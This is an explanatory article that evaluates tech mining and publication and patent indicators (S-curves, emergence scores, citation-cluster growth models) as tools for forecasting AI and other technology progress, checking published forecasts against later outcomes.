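# Tech mining and publication and patent indicators as a way to forecast AI progress: the track record

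## What tech mining is and what the 2021 AI forecasting agenda said of it

Tech mining means counting publication and patent records and analyzing their text to inform decisions about technology. An analyst gathers the records on a topic, such as a type of battery, and works out who is active in it, which subtopics are growing and where the work takes place. Companies use the results to watch competitors and choose research projects, and governments use them to judge how their countries are doing in a field. The counting methods come from bibliometrics (also called scientometrics), which measures research through papers, authors, citations and similar records. Tech mining adds text analysis of titles, abstracts and patent claims.

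Research usually comes before products, and publication and patent records are dated, so a rising count of papers or patents might give forecasters an early indicator, meaning a measured series that people take as a sign of something harder to measure, such as progress in a field. *Forecasting AI progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2021), a research agenda in the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, suggested looking in these records for indicators of progress in artificial intelligence (AI). But forecasting how much a field will publish is different from forecasting what its technology will be able to do. Researchers can publish many papers on an approach that never works, and a small group can make a large advance in a single paper.

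### Origins

Tech mining developed around Alan Porter's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology. According to *Text Clumping for Technical Intelligence* (Porter and Zhang, 2012), the group had analysed research records since the 1970s and began writing software to do this in 1993. In 1995 Porter and Detampel described "technology opportunities analysis", an early version of the approach. The name comes from a 2005 book by Porter and Cunningham, which lists 13 management issues, about 39 questions under them and more than 200 indicators that might help answer those questions.

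Most of those indicators cover who is doing what, where and when. In *Tech mining*, a review of the field, Porter, Zhang and Newman (2024) acknowledge that answering how and why also requires human insight. Robinson and colleagues had included that insight by 2013 in "forecasting innovation pathways", a method in which experts attend workshops and use tech mining results to lay out the routes by which a technology might reach the market.

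Some of the main authors have a commercial interest in the method. Porter and Nils Newman work for Search Technology, which makes the tech mining program VantagePoint, as they disclose in the 2024 review. *What Knowledge to Extract from "Tech Mining"?* (Porter and Newman, 2022) identifies Porter as the firm's director of research and development. The 2005 book relies heavily on VantagePoint. This commercial interest is a reason to give extra weight to tests by outsiders, though it does not make these authors' results wrong.

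### From a search query to a map of the field

Tech mining starts with a search query. For a study of dye-sensitised solar cells, which use a dye to absorb light, Porter and Zhang searched two databases of abstracts for the years 2001 to 2010 and merged the results into 5,784 records. Any paper the query misses is left out of every later figure.

Most of the work is cleaning the data. Software extracted noun phrases from the titles and abstracts and added the keywords, which gave 90,980 phrases, many of them noise or duplicates. Porter and Zhang removed stopwords and general academic vocabulary and merged variants of the same phrase, such as singulars and plurals, leaving 65,379. Dropping phrases that occurred in only one record reduced the list to 23,311. They then screened the phrases manually, merged related terms and applied a weighting that favours phrases concentrated in particular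 records, which left 2,008. Author and organisation names need similar cleaning, since one university can appear under many spellings.

Removing terms that appear in only one record is reasonable for describing a field, but it is a drawback for forecasting because a new idea often starts in a single paper.

The analyst next groups the remaining phrases into topics. Porter and Zhang used a form of principal components analysis, which groups phrases that tend to occur in the same records, and got 12 groups from the most frequent phrases. When their team applied topic modelling, a different grouping method, to the solar-cell records from one of the two databases, the resulting topics had quite different emphases. In a parallel exercise on conference papers about technology management, human judges showed no clear preference among the methods. A topic's measured growth rate therefore depends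 partly on the method used to define the topic.

Porter and colleagues' showcase, a study of hybrid and electric vehicles for the Swedish company SKF, illustrates the later steps. The analysts began by describing the manufacturers, regulators and infrastructure around the technology. They then mined patents to identify the vehicles' main subsystems and counted, for instance, which universities published most on each of five subsystems. Changes in research emphasis over time suggested possible applications. Workshop participants split into small groups to consider three market segments and three world regions, and they extensively rewrote the analysts' draft map. The finished map arranges goals, components and research needs in columns for the present (2012), 2015 and 2020.

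This map would be hard to score as a forecast because it shows what might matter and roughly when, but gives no probabilities. A decade later, Porter and colleagues remark that electric vehicles were rapidly overtaking hybrids, but they do not check the map's entries against what happened. Readers also cannot tell how much of the map came from the patents and how much from the participants.

The group also has a more mechanical tool, the emergence score, which measures how new, persistent and fast-growing a technical term is in a body of papers or patents. *Looking to the Future* (Porter, 2022) also requires that a community of researchers use the term. It gives the usual window as ten periods, typically years, with three to set a baseline and seven in which the term is active. Term scores can then be used to calculate scores for the organisations or countries that use the terms. In nanotechnology,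 China's score rose from 121 for 1991–2000 to 1,201 for 2006–2015, while that of the United States rose from 177 to 485. These scores reflect what researchers write about, not how well the resulting materials or devices perform.

### From a count to a forecast

Porter (2009), in *Tech Mining for Future-Oriented Technology Analyses*, lists among the uses of the method that it supplies time series for trend extrapolation and growth modelling. The usual growth model is the S-curve, or logistic curve, which rises slowly, then fast, and then levels off at a ceiling:

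N(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − T)))

Here N(t) is the cumulative number of papers or patents by year t, K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate and T is the midpoint, the year in which the total reaches half of K. The forecaster finds the values of K, r and T that best fit the counts so far, then extends the curve to predict future counts. Some forecasters also treat the curve's stage (growth, maturity or saturation) as the stage of the technology itself.

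Early data provide very little information about K. For example, two hypothetical fields could both have r = 0.5, one with a ceiling of 1,000 papers and a midpoint in year 10, and the other with a ceiling of 2,000 papers and a midpoint in year 11.39.

| Year | Total with K = 1,000, T = 10 | Total with K = 2,000, T = 11.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29 | 30 |
| 6 | 119 | 127 |
| 10 | 500 | 666 |
| 15 | 924 | 1,718 |
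| 20 | 993 | 1,973 |

In year 6 the totals differ by about 6%, and a slightly different search query could easily shift a count by more than that. Yet one field will end up twice as large as the other. Long before the midpoint, N(t) is close to the exponential K·exp(r(t − T)), so the data determine only the product K·exp(−rT). Doubling the ceiling and making the midpoint later by ln 2 / r, which is 1.39 years here, leaves that product unchanged. The example understates the difficulty because it treats r as known, while a real forecaster has to estimate it from the same few points.

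Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues (2022) write in *Beyond S-curves* that a forecast is most useful while a technology is young, when the curve is least certain, and that most of the growth has already happened by the time the fit is good. They also point out that nobody had confirmed that all technologies follow an S-curve. They add that document counts depend on how someone assigns documents to technologies, and that counting gives a trivial paper the same weight as an important one.

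They then made a comparison missing from the literature, forecasting publication counts with both S-curves and ARIMA, a standard statistical model that projects a series from its own recent values and errors. The data came from the preprint server arXiv, which held more than two million articles in over 170 technical domains. The two methods did about equally well for most technologies, but for a minority of emerging ones the S-curve's average percentage error rose by two orders of magnitude. A neural network did better than both, with an error 13.5% lower on average than the next best method. Glavackij and colleagues recommend ARIMA over the S-curve for practitioners who want a simple method.

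This is fairly damaging for the S-curve, since its failures were among young technologies, for which people most want forecasts. It is less damaging for tech mining, because other models produced usable forecasts from the same counts. All the forecasts were of numbers of papers, which Glavackij and colleagues use as a proxy for technological development, citing evidence that trends appear in articles four to five years before they appear in patents. They did not test this proxy against any measure of what the technologies could do.

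### The agenda and its survey

The 2021 agenda came out of a Delphi survey, in which organisers question experts anonymously over several rounds and show them the group's answers between rounds. The figures here come from the August 2020 version of *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020). The team invited 32 experts in economics, technology forecasting, AI forecasting or foresight. Fifteen took part: five from academia, four from industry, four from nonprofits and two from government. In the first round, they wrote down which questions and methods researchers should prioritise. In the second, 12 of them rated the combined list from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility, and could skip items.

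Tech mining appeared in the item "Data science (e.g. tech mining, bibliometrics, scientometrics)".

| Method | Importance | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Data science, including tech mining | 3.67 | 4.00 |
| Extrapolation | 4.07 | 4.40 |
| Hybrid methods (statistical and judgmental) | 4.52 | 3.78 |
| Average of all methods | 3.64 | 3.88 |

That puts tech mining 17th of 29 methods for importance. In their appendix on statistical methods, Gruetzemacher and colleagues call it unexpected that the experts did not rate it higher, given how widely technology forecasters use it. The score is weak evidence, however, because only six people rated tech mining for importance and five for feasibility. The standard deviation for importance was 1.51, and among methods with at least five raters, only prediction markets had a larger one. Ratings of 5, 5, 4, 4, 3 and 1 would give exactly the reported mean,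 median and spread, so a single sceptic may account for the middling score. The standard error is about 0.6 points, larger than the gap between tech mining and extrapolation.

The categories also overlap. Fitting a trend to publication counts is extrapolation, and the method called "forecasting innovation pathways" is a hybrid because it includes workshops. An expert who gave hybrid methods a 5 might have had something similar to Porter's procedure in mind. It is unclear how many experts rated hybrid methods, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the number as six in a table, five in the text and two in a footnote. The composition of the panel may also have affected the ratings. Five of the 15 participants had published nothing on the topic and came from the development of forecasting platforms such as prediction markets, whereas all 17 experts who did not respond had published on it.

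Gruetzemacher and colleagues made their proposals for tech mining in a few sentences, spread across the agenda's sections on indicators, modelling and scenarios. They wanted researchers to use scientometrics to find indicators for statistical models of AI progress. They expected AI forecasters to benefit from existing work that spots fast-growing research or projects its growth, such as the forecasts of Klavans, Boyack and Murdick. They also suggested building those forecasts into broader models of AI progress. They thought it likely that bibliometric analysis, adjusted by experts in some way, could generate plausible scenarios for the development of advanced AI, and called this challenging but valuable. They did not test any of these ideas themselves, but asked for someone to evaluate the technique in the context of AI.

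The request for an evaluation fits the survey, in which the experts rated how best to validate forecasts of AI progress as the most important of the listed research questions, at 4.62.

In the agenda, Gruetzemacher and colleagues also argue that the hard part of extrapolation in general is finding an indicator that both has enough data and signals something decision makers care about. This warning applies strongly to tech mining. Publication counts easily provide enough data, but whether they signal anything about capability is an open question. The agenda's example of a successful extrapolation used chess ratings instead. In their 1995 textbook, Russell and Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and correctly projected that a program would pass the human champion in 1997. A count of chess-programming papers would not have given them that date, because it doesn't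 measure how well programs play.

In *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher (2019) had already set a stricter standard, writing that a technology indicator should ideally measure how well the technology functions, apply equally to the older technology it replaces, and have enough historical data. A count of papers does not meet the first requirement. The article acknowledges that indicators meeting every requirement are often unavailable and that forecasters then have to make do. It includes tech mining in its survey of available techniques. Its own new method, judgmental distillation mapping, depends on a diverse group of experts.

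Gruetzemacher's other forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on a large scale, also rely on expert judgment. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed attendees of three AI conferences in 2018 and fitted probability distributions to their answers. The median respondent gave even odds that AI would be able to do 90% of paid human tasks within 25 years. That estimate did not use publication or patent counts. In a doctoral dissertation also titled *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher (2020) set out to demonstrate techniques including bibliometric analysis, a survey, interviews and a Delphi study. The abstract reports forecasts from two of the techniques but does not name them.

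## Case forecasts checked against later events

Technology forecasters rarely check how their forecasts turned out. Huang, Porter and colleagues did so in *An Assessment of Technology Forecasting* (2019) for their group's work on dye-sensitised solar cells, in which a dye coats a film of a semiconductor such as titanium dioxide and passes electrons to it.

In September 2017, Huang and colleagues searched Derwent Innovation, which covers more than 50 patent offices, and found 8,155 patent records published from 1991 to 2016. They compared these with the conclusions of the group's earlier studies, which were based mostly on data up to about 2010. Three of the five authors (Porter, Zhang and Guo) had helped write those studies, and no outsider graded them. The earlier studies gave no probabilities, and Huang and colleagues did not compare them with a simple baseline, such as assuming that nothing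 would change. The result is therefore a list of hits and misses, with no way to calculate an overall score.

### When the technology would mature

Huang and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the patent totals and treated its midpoint as the start of maturity. The midpoint fell in 2010 when they used data up to 2010, and in 2012 when they used data up to 2016. They made both fits in the retrospective, so the method would have given the 2010 date at the time, but that date may not have been published then.

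The two-year error matters because a midpoint in 2010 implies that yearly patenting peaked that year, the last in the data, while the later fit has it rising until 2012. The two fits also had different ceilings. Huang and colleagues call this surprising, but it should be expected because a ceiling is hard to estimate from early data.

They blame the timing error on inadequate data rather than the method. This defence does not work for a forecast, because a forecaster in 2010 never has the data for 2011 to 2016. They advise updating often and keeping the horizon short, which is sensible, but in doing so they more or less concede that the curve can date a peak only once it has arrived.

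The 2012 date is uncertain too. Patent offices usually publish an application about 18 months after the first filing, so the most recent years of a patent series look low. Huang and colleagues mention this lag but still treat the slowdown as real. They are probably right, because much of the decline began around 2013, early enough for the offices to have published most of the applications.

Porter, Guo and colleagues handled the same problem well in an earlier study, *Forecasting Innovation Pathways*. Their data, which ran to 2009, showed a recent drop in patents. They dismissed it as an artefact of how the database groups related patents, and patenting did continue to rise.

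They also suggested, more boldly, that the technology "could well be on the brink of major commercialization", because papers and patents had surged around 2003 and business news about the cells from 2008. The retrospective does not assess this claim, though it would have mattered more to an investor than anything else in the study, and gives no figures for sales or cell efficiency.

### Countries and companies

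In a 2014 study, Zhou and colleagues named Japan and the United States as the main patenting countries and pointed to growing activity in South Korea. Huang and colleagues, revisiting that study in their retrospective, confirm Japan's strength and South Korea's rise. Zhou and colleagues missed China, whose share of applications grew sharply after 2011.

Huang and colleagues say that such growth is hard to predict early on, with limited information. Yet they also find that the patents from 2008 to 2010, taken alone, already pointed to growth in China. The group's own data gave another sign, as Chinese organisations had 413 of the 2,168 Science Citation Index papers, or about 19%, in the set that Porter and colleagues collected up to 2009. At least some of the information was therefore available but hidden by totals over the whole period, although the right window is easier to pick in hindsight.

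Two studies from 2012 ranked companies by patents. Their lists of leading companies matched later events less well. Konarka, an American start-up on both lists, filed for bankruptcy in May 2012. Nanosolar, on the first list, failed in 2013, and its main product was a different kind of thin-film cell. Nippon Oil, second on the later list, also dropped out of the leading group. Samsung, Sony, Sharp and Fujikura kept patenting, though Sony had only 3 patents in 2014–2016. Sekisui Chemical went from 11 patents in the years up to 2010 to 99 in 2011–2016, second to Fujikura.

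Some of this apparent change comes from the counting. The later 2012 list gives Fujikura, Sony and Sharp 17 patents each for 1991–2010, while the retrospective gives them 99, 77 and 93 for the same years. Late-arriving records may explain part of the gap, and different search terms or company-name matching may explain the rest. Samsung topped both of the 2012 lists but ranks sixth in the newer counts for the period up to 2010. The 2012 lists were therefore unreliable even as a record of patenting at the time.

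Huang and colleagues reasonably conclude from the bankruptcies that analysts also need to look into each company's background, because start-ups depend on venture capital, which patent counts do not measure.

### Sub-technologies, materials and products

The 2014 study had forecast which patent classes would grow. The group drew up a separate map of materials and products with the help of a workshop of about ten people, roughly half of whom had particular knowledge of these solar cells.

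| Item | Earlier expectation | Patents up to 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Photovoltaic semiconductor devices (H01L-31/04) | Stay in the lead for several years | Led until 2012, then fell to very few |
| Electrochemical generators (H01M-14/00) | Stay in the lead for several years | Led until 2012, then fell to very few |
| Light-sensitive devices (H01G-09/20) | Steady growth | Grew fairly steadily and became the leading class |
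| Organic solid-state devices (H01L-51/42) | Rapid development | No rapid development |
| Titanium dioxide, zinc oxide, tin dioxide | Already in use | Remained the most important materials |
| Cadmium sulfide, cadmium telluride, copper indium diselenide | Advance in the short to medium term | Fell short |
| 3D solar cells | Emerge in the short to medium term | Little activity |
| Nanoparticle-based cells | Emerge in the short to medium term | Strong growth, then decline |
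| Organic solar cells | Flourish in the long term | Grew quickly from 2008, declined from 2013 |
| Quantum dot solar cells | Flourish in the long term | Stable growth |

The forecast for titanium dioxide was right, but so was the assumption that nothing would change. The group's forecasts of new developments had mixed results. Quantum dot cells were probably its best forecast, and the cadmium compounds and 3D cells were clear misses. Huang and colleagues also found growth in several other patent classes that the earlier study hadn't highlighted. They concede that the old forecasts were rough and hard to trace.

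Another problem with patent classes is that the classification changes. The 2014 study reported that a class for organic electrolytes (H01M-10/40) had nearly disappeared after 2008. But the 2010 edition of the classification had abolished that class and moved its contents elsewhere, so the disappearance may have had little to do with the technology.

These grades all measure patenting. A material counts as a success if inventors kept mentioning it in patents, whether or not it made better cells. The group had not promised much more. Porter and colleagues wrote that scenarios built on such a map are best used to help managers and policymakers think through their options, not to forecast how likely each path is.

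The largest omission is perovskite cells, which grew out of the same line of research. In 2009 researchers in Japan replaced the dye with a perovskite, a type of light-absorbing crystal, and within a few years perovskite cells were far more efficient than dye-sensitised ones. The group did not list perovskite among its materials for the short, medium or long term, which is understandable because its data ended in 2009, when there was hardly anything to count. But the retrospective, written years later, attributes the decline of organic cells to the many other new types of solar cell without discussing perovskites. The search query may be part of the reason, since it requires words such as "dye" and "sensitised", which papers on a successor technology may not use.

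### The emergence score

The group's more recent work replaces much of this judgement with the emergence score, calculated over three base years and the seven active years that follow. Carley, Newman and colleagues (2018), in *An indicator of technical emergence*, describe the filters that a term has to pass first:

- It appears in at least three different years and at least seven records.
- It appears in fewer than 15% of the records from the base years.
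- At least twice as many records contain it in the active years as in the base years.
- More than one author uses it, and these authors did not all write the same papers together.

The score then measures how fast use of the term is growing. *Emergence Scoring to Identify Frontier R&D Topics and Key Players*, by Porter, Garner and colleagues, gives the calculation. Let n1 to n7 be the number of records containing the term in each active year, and N1 to N7 the total number of records in those years.

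Score = 2A + R + S, where

A = (n5 + n6 + n7) / (√N5 + √N6 + √N7) − (n1 + n2 + n3) / (√N1 + √N2 + √N3)

R = 10 × [(n6 + n7) / (√N6 + √N7) − (n4 + n5) / (√N4 + √N5)]

S = 10 × (n7/√N7 − n4/√N4) / 3

In a hypothetical field with 100 papers every year, a term that appears in 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8 of them over seven years has an A of 0.47, an R of 3.5 and an S of 1.67, for a score of 6.1. Most of this score comes from R and S, which cover only the last four years. A term counts as emergent if it scores above 1.77, the square root of pi. Porter and colleagues wanted a cut-off between 1.5 and 2, and say that the link to pi is incidental.

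Dividing the number of papers that use a term (n) by the square root of the number of papers in the field (N) gives the term a positive score even if it only keeps pace with the field. If a term always appears in 10% of papers and the field grows from 100 papers a year to 400, n/√N rises from 1 to 2. Common terms gain the most. Liu and Porter (2020), in *A 3-dimensional Analysis for Evaluating Technology Emergence Indicators*, reran the original method on solar-cell papers from 2003 to 2012. The top term, with a score of 134.58, was "dye sensitized solar cell DSSC", which is the name of the field and appears in 79% of the records. Their revised version removes very common terms and requires a term to grow at least 1.5 times as much as the field.

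Researchers have backtested both versions, meaning they tested them on past years whose outcome was already known. Porter and colleagues counted how many records contained each term in the three years after the ten-year window. In the solar-cell papers, terms scoring above 2 appeared in an average of 149.7 records each, compared with 37.1 for terms scoring below zero. But the high-scoring terms were already more common in the three years before, averaging 48.2 records against 14.5. Dividing the later average by the earlier one better shows whether the score predicted growth.

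| Field | Version of the score | Growth ratio, high-scoring terms | Growth ratio, terms below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big data | 2018 | 1.73 | 1.50 |
| Nonlinear programming | 2018 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| Dye-sensitised solar cells | 2018 | 3.11 | 2.56 |
| Nonlinear programming | 2020 | 1.14 | 1.25 |
| Nano-enabled drug delivery | 2020 | 1.35 | 1.43 |
| Dye-sensitised solar cells | 2020 | 1.71 | 1.16 |

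The high-scoring terms grew more in only three of the six comparisons, two of them on solar cells. So the score is fairly good at finding terms that will remain prominent, but its ability to predict further growth, which is harder, seems to depend on the field. Porter and colleagues report weak preliminary results for flash memory and light-emitting diodes. Their 2018 test probably also makes the score look better than it is, because they used the test's results to choose the cut-off, which let information from after the forecast date into the backtest (leakage).

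Carley and colleagues found a clearer advantage in the solar-cell papers, though it shrank over time. Terms that the score flagged as emergent in 1991–2000 grew by 97% a year over the next three years, compared with 21% for all terms. The figures were 45% and 19% for 1996–2005, and 34% and 20% for 2001–2010. A term flagged in 2000–2009 had only a 36% chance of being flagged again in 2001–2010, even though the windows share nine of their ten years.

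The top solar-cell terms in Liu and Porter's revised version include "photoanode", "counter electrode", "zinc oxide" and "power conversion efficiency". Most are standard parts, materials or measurements, and a specialist would have learned little from them. Perovskite is not in the top ten, although the data run to 2012. Carley and colleagues accept that the score cannot detect a new idea soon after it appears, and that a panel of experts might notice one earlier. They see more value in using it to find the authors and organisations that work on emergent topics.

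### The tech emergence contest

In *Contest*, Porter, Youtie and colleagues (2018) offered their own score as a base model and asked for better ways to find emerging topics within a field. VPInstitute, an organisation linked to Search Technology, set the rules. Contestants received ten years of abstracts and had to name about ten terms that would be especially active in the next two years. The judges would count the records containing each term in those two years and compare that count with the count for the previous two. They would also consider how interesting they found the terms, without an exact formula.

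*Measuring tech emergence* (Porter, Chiavetta and Newman, 2020) describes a contest on synthetic biology. Thirteen teams entered and used at least 19 methods between them, including text, citation and network analysis. A team led by Jin Mao of Wuhan University won, and one led by Shuo Xu of Beijing University of Technology came second.

VPInstitute's *Measuring Tech Emergence* page says several entrants "performed rather well", but it gives no hit rates and no comparison with the group's own score or with a simple rule such as picking the terms that had grown fastest. Entrants got the data on 22 April 2019 and the organisers announced the winners on 28 June, so the two years to be predicted were already over when the entrants chose. The organisers withheld the records from those years, but anyone who followed synthetic biology would have had some idea of what had become popular.

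## Statistical tests over thousands of research topics

A forecaster who picks ten terms in one field may do well by luck, or because that field is easy to predict. To measure how often a method is right, researchers have to apply it to many topics and count the errors. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, launched Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE), a programme with ambitions on this scale. It ran until 2017 and aimed to alert analysts to emerging areas two to five years ahead, using papers and patents in English and Chinese.

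### Deciding what counts as success

FUSE struggled to define what counted as a correct forecast. *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020) gives an inside account of the problem, as Dewey Murdick was the programme's founding manager. The programme tried comparing rankings of document groups with experts' opinions, and rankings of technical terms with how often researchers later used them. Small counts made growth rates unstable, and results changed with the threshold for calling something emergent. Later information also leaked into the training data. Murdick and Klavans (2026) say in *Keeping Pace with the Frontier* that none of the FUSE teams fully met the accuracy requirements.

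The eventual pass mark came from weather forecasting. Forecasters who warn of a major storm three days ahead are right about one time in three, and they miss about half of the storms that do arrive. In the terms used for research topics, their precision (the share of flagged topics that did grow) is 33%, and their recall (the share of growing topics that they had flagged) is 50%. The Critical Success Index (CSI) combines the two:

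CSI = correct flags / (correct flags + false alarms + misses)

Suppose 100 topics grow. With 50% recall, the forecaster flags 50 of them and misses 50. Those 50 correct flags are a third of all flags, so the other 100 are false alarms. The CSI is 50 / (50 + 100 + 50), or 25%.

The CSI ignores unflagged topics that did not grow. This makes sense for rare events, because if only 5% of topics grew, a forecaster who never flagged anything would be right about 95% of them. Flagging topics at random would give a precision equal to the base rate, 5%. With 150 random flags for every 100 growing topics, the CSI would be about 3%, so a CSI of 25% is well above chance even though most of the flags are wrong.

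### The Klavans, Boyack and Murdick model

Klavans and colleagues twice used citations to sort tens of millions of papers from the Scopus database into research clusters, each a group of papers on one topic. They built the first set, of 91,726 clusters, from papers published up to 2012 and then added later papers to those clusters. They built the second set, of 104,677 clusters, in 2019 with a better algorithm.

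They tried to predict which clusters would show exceptional growth over the next three years, meaning a rise of more than 8% a year in the cluster's share of all papers. They used shares because the database itself keeps growing, and they measured growth from the cluster's peak year, when its share was the highest up to the forecast date. A cluster at its peak in the forecast year therefore has to increase its share by 26% in three years. A cluster five years past its peak has to end up 85% above that peak in the same time, which very few clusters manage.

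Klavans and colleagues tested ten indicators with probit regression, a statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, and kept four:

Score = 0.292 × stage + 0.473 × paper recency + 0.100 × change in reference recency + 0.113 × papers in top journals

- Stage is 1 / (years since the peak + 1).
- Paper recency is the average of 1 / (age + 1) over the cluster's papers from the past ten years.
- Change in reference recency compares how recent the works cited by the cluster's papers are with the cluster's own ten-year average.
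- Papers in top journals is the number of articles that year in 250 highly cited journals, on a logarithmic scale.

All four variables are standardised, so each weight applies to a difference of one standard deviation. Cluster size added almost nothing once these four were in the model.

To test the score, they ranked the clusters by it and flagged the highest. The results below compare forecasts from 2014 with outcomes in 2017, for clusters from the older set that had at least 20 papers in 2014. The base rates and CSIs are calculated from their counts and percentages.

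| Field | Clusters | Base rate | Precision | Recall | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied physics | 2,451 | 5.7% | 45.9% | 68.3% | 38% |
| Computing | 3,261 | 5.3% | 42.9% | 64.5% | 35% |
| Biochemistry | 2,685 | 3.6% | 42.1% | 62.2% | 34% |
| Medicine | 5,466 | 2.1% | 35.4% | 51.3% | 26% |
| Basic physics | 877 | 1.1% | 35.7% | 50.0% | 26% |
| Engineering | 2,907 | 5.6% | 33.9% | 50.3% | 25% |
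| Sustainability | 3,618 | 3.7% | 30.7% | 45.5% | 22% |
| Infectious disease | 971 | 2.2% | 31.0% | 42.9% | 22% |
| Civics (law, economics, politics) | 4,473 | 3.5% | 19.7% | 29.7% | 13% |

Six of the nine fields passed, though basic physics had only ten growing clusters and would have failed with one fewer correct flag. In computing, the model flagged 111 of the 172 clusters that grew and wrongly flagged 148 others. Its precision was therefore about 43%, roughly eight times the base rate. It did better in computer vision and language, the discipline closest to AI, with a precision of 50.8% and a recall of 76.7%.

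Eight of the ten highest-scoring computing clusters grew exceptionally, including software-defined networks (45.9% a year), the internet of things (54.8%) and wireless charging for electric vehicles (20.2%). The two misses were research on monitoring household appliances' power use, which grew 4.4% a year, and research on energy efficiency in mobile phone networks, which shrank slightly. None of the ten was about neural networks, although deep learning was already transforming computer vision by 2014. A neural network cluster may have ranked lower.

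Part of this success comes from the definition of growth. Among the larger clusters in 2013, 18% of those at their peak went on to grow exceptionally, compared with 0.03% of those more than five years past it. Flagging every cluster at its peak that year would have given a recall of 82% and a CSI of 17%. This simple rule is a fairer comparison than random flagging, and it gets more than halfway to the pass mark. The full model did better, with a CSI above 25%.

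### How well the result holds up

Klavans and colleagues set the number of flags at 1.5 times the number of clusters that grew, which is a problem because a real forecaster doesn't know that number. This choice also makes recall always 1.5 times precision, so the two requirements amount to one. It does not affect the ranking of the clusters, but a forecaster who guessed the number badly would get a lower score.

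The choice of years matters more. In the older set, forecasts from 2012 onwards are free of leakage through the clusters, because later papers did not change how earlier ones were grouped. Outcomes were available for 2012, 2013 and 2014. The model fell short of 25% in 2012 and passed it in 2013 and 2014, but Klavans and colleagues also used those last two years to fit the weights. This required outcomes from 2016 and 2017, which nobody had at the time of the forecasts.

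The model probably overfits only slightly, since it has four weights and more than 160,000 observations. Weights fitted to 2008 and 2009 were also similar for the two most important indicators. But the model has not passed in any leak-free year that wasn't used to fit it. Klavans and colleagues could not explain why the score dipped for 2010 to 2012, but they suspected either the way they had added later papers or flaws in the older clustering algorithm.

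The newer set scored higher, with 48.2% precision and 72.7% recall in computing for 2014. But its clusters used citations through 2019, so a 2014 paper could be grouped based on how later authors cited it. Klavans and colleagues estimate that such citations move fewer than 1% of papers between clusters each year, but they did not measure the effect on the CSI.

The clusters also affect the outcome the forecast has to match. Software-defined networking grew by 45.9% a year in the older set of clusters and by 24.7% in the newer set, over the same three years. Direct communication between devices grew by 27.8% a year in the older set and by 14.0% in the newer one.

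The model was weakest on new topics. All the results above exclude clusters with fewer than 20 papers in the forecast year, and when Klavans and colleagues included them, neither set reached 25% in any year. This is partly because small numbers are noisy. A cluster with five papers needs only seven papers three years later to count as exceptional. In the newer set's top ten for 2014, the five largest clusters all grew, but only one of the five smallest did. Users told the researchers that they cared little about clusters below 20 papers, which is reasonable for planning research budgets. But small clusters matter for early warning because many new ideas would first appear there.

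### The 2018 picks for AI

Klavans and colleagues also published forecasts for 2018 to 2021, with no leakage at all. Their top ten in computer vision and language, by score, were:

| Cluster | Papers in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Generative adversarial networks | 964 |
| Intelligent fault diagnosis | 142 |
| Convolutional neural networks | 4,238 |
| Semantic image segmentation | 1,038 |
| Deep computational models | 58 |
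| Image captioning | 615 |
| Hate speech detection | 105 |
| ReLU networks (a common type of neural network) | 62 |
| Few-shot learning (learning from a few examples) | 53 |
| Word embedding (representing words as lists of numbers) | 1,831 |

They planned to score these forecasts once they had data through 2021. It is unclear whether anyone did. The list looks sensible, but an AI researcher in 2018 could have written much of it from memory. Convolutional networks, for example, already had more than 4,000 papers that year.

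Topics also split, which would make the list harder to score. Murdick and Klavans, who group papers by the references they share, describe a 2018 cluster on generative adversarial networks for image editing. By 2021 it had split into clusters on filling in missing parts of videos, biometric security, video compression and the manipulation of the networks' internal representations. If the 2018 cluster stops growing because its researchers have moved to the newer clusters, it is debatable whether a forecast of growth was wrong.

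A bigger limitation is that ranking existing clusters cannot flag a topic that has no cluster yet. Murdick and Klavans found nine clusters on language models, with 12,273 papers, in their 2018 map, and 92 clusters, with 30,220 papers, in their 2024 map. One of the new clusters, on large pre-trained models for outlining structures in medical images, consists almost entirely of papers from 2023 and 2024. In 2018, the method could at best have flagged a neighbouring topic such as word embedding.

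### The forecasts in use at Georgetown

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Murdick worked, put a version of the model into its Map of Science, a public website for exploring research clusters. CSET also used the forecasts to identify the AI topics it expected to be most active.

Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021) describe this version in *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*. They merged four databases, including one of Chinese research, and grouped 104.9 million documents into 126,915 clusters. They kept the four weights from 2020 instead of fitting new ones, but gave the weight of 0.1 to a different variable, how recently other papers had cited the cluster.

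Their backtests were more demanding in one respect, because they repeated the clustering nine times with different random seeds for each of three periods between 2014 and 2019. The average CSI was 17%, well below the pass mark. For AI clusters it averaged 19% but ranged from 8% to 43%, mainly because the random seed changed which clusters counted as AI. A single run could therefore have made the method look much better or worse for AI than it was on average. Rahkovsky and colleagues attribute the lower average to sparser citation links in the merged data. They still published forecasts for May 2020 to May 2023, flagging 161 of the 600 AI clusters.

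In 2026 CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) reported in *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science* that the model's precision "over time" was only about 10%. The CSI can never be higher than precision, because misses add to its denominator, so the model's CSI was at most about 10%. That is less than half the pass mark and well below the 17% in the backtests. The figure is credible because ETO had little reason to understate the performance of its own organisation's tool, but ETO does not say which years the figure covers or give a separate one for AI.

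How bad 10% is depends on what share of all clusters are growing. ETO puts that share at under 9% in the data for its replacement model. If that figure applied to the old model too, its flags would have been barely better than random. But the two figures may describe different clusters. ETO's *Documentation* for the Map of Science says that the old model made forecasts only for clusters with at least 20 papers in the past 12 months, and ETO does not say whether the 9% has the same restriction. CSET also rebuilt the clusters from scratch in December 2025, using the similarity of titles and abstracts as well as citations, according to ETO's *Documentation* for the underlying dataset.

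About 4% of the larger clusters in the 2020 study grew exceptionally, so a precision of 10% would be about two and a half times better than random. The old model was therefore probably slightly to moderately useful, well short of the eightfold improvement over random that it achieved in computing in the original test.

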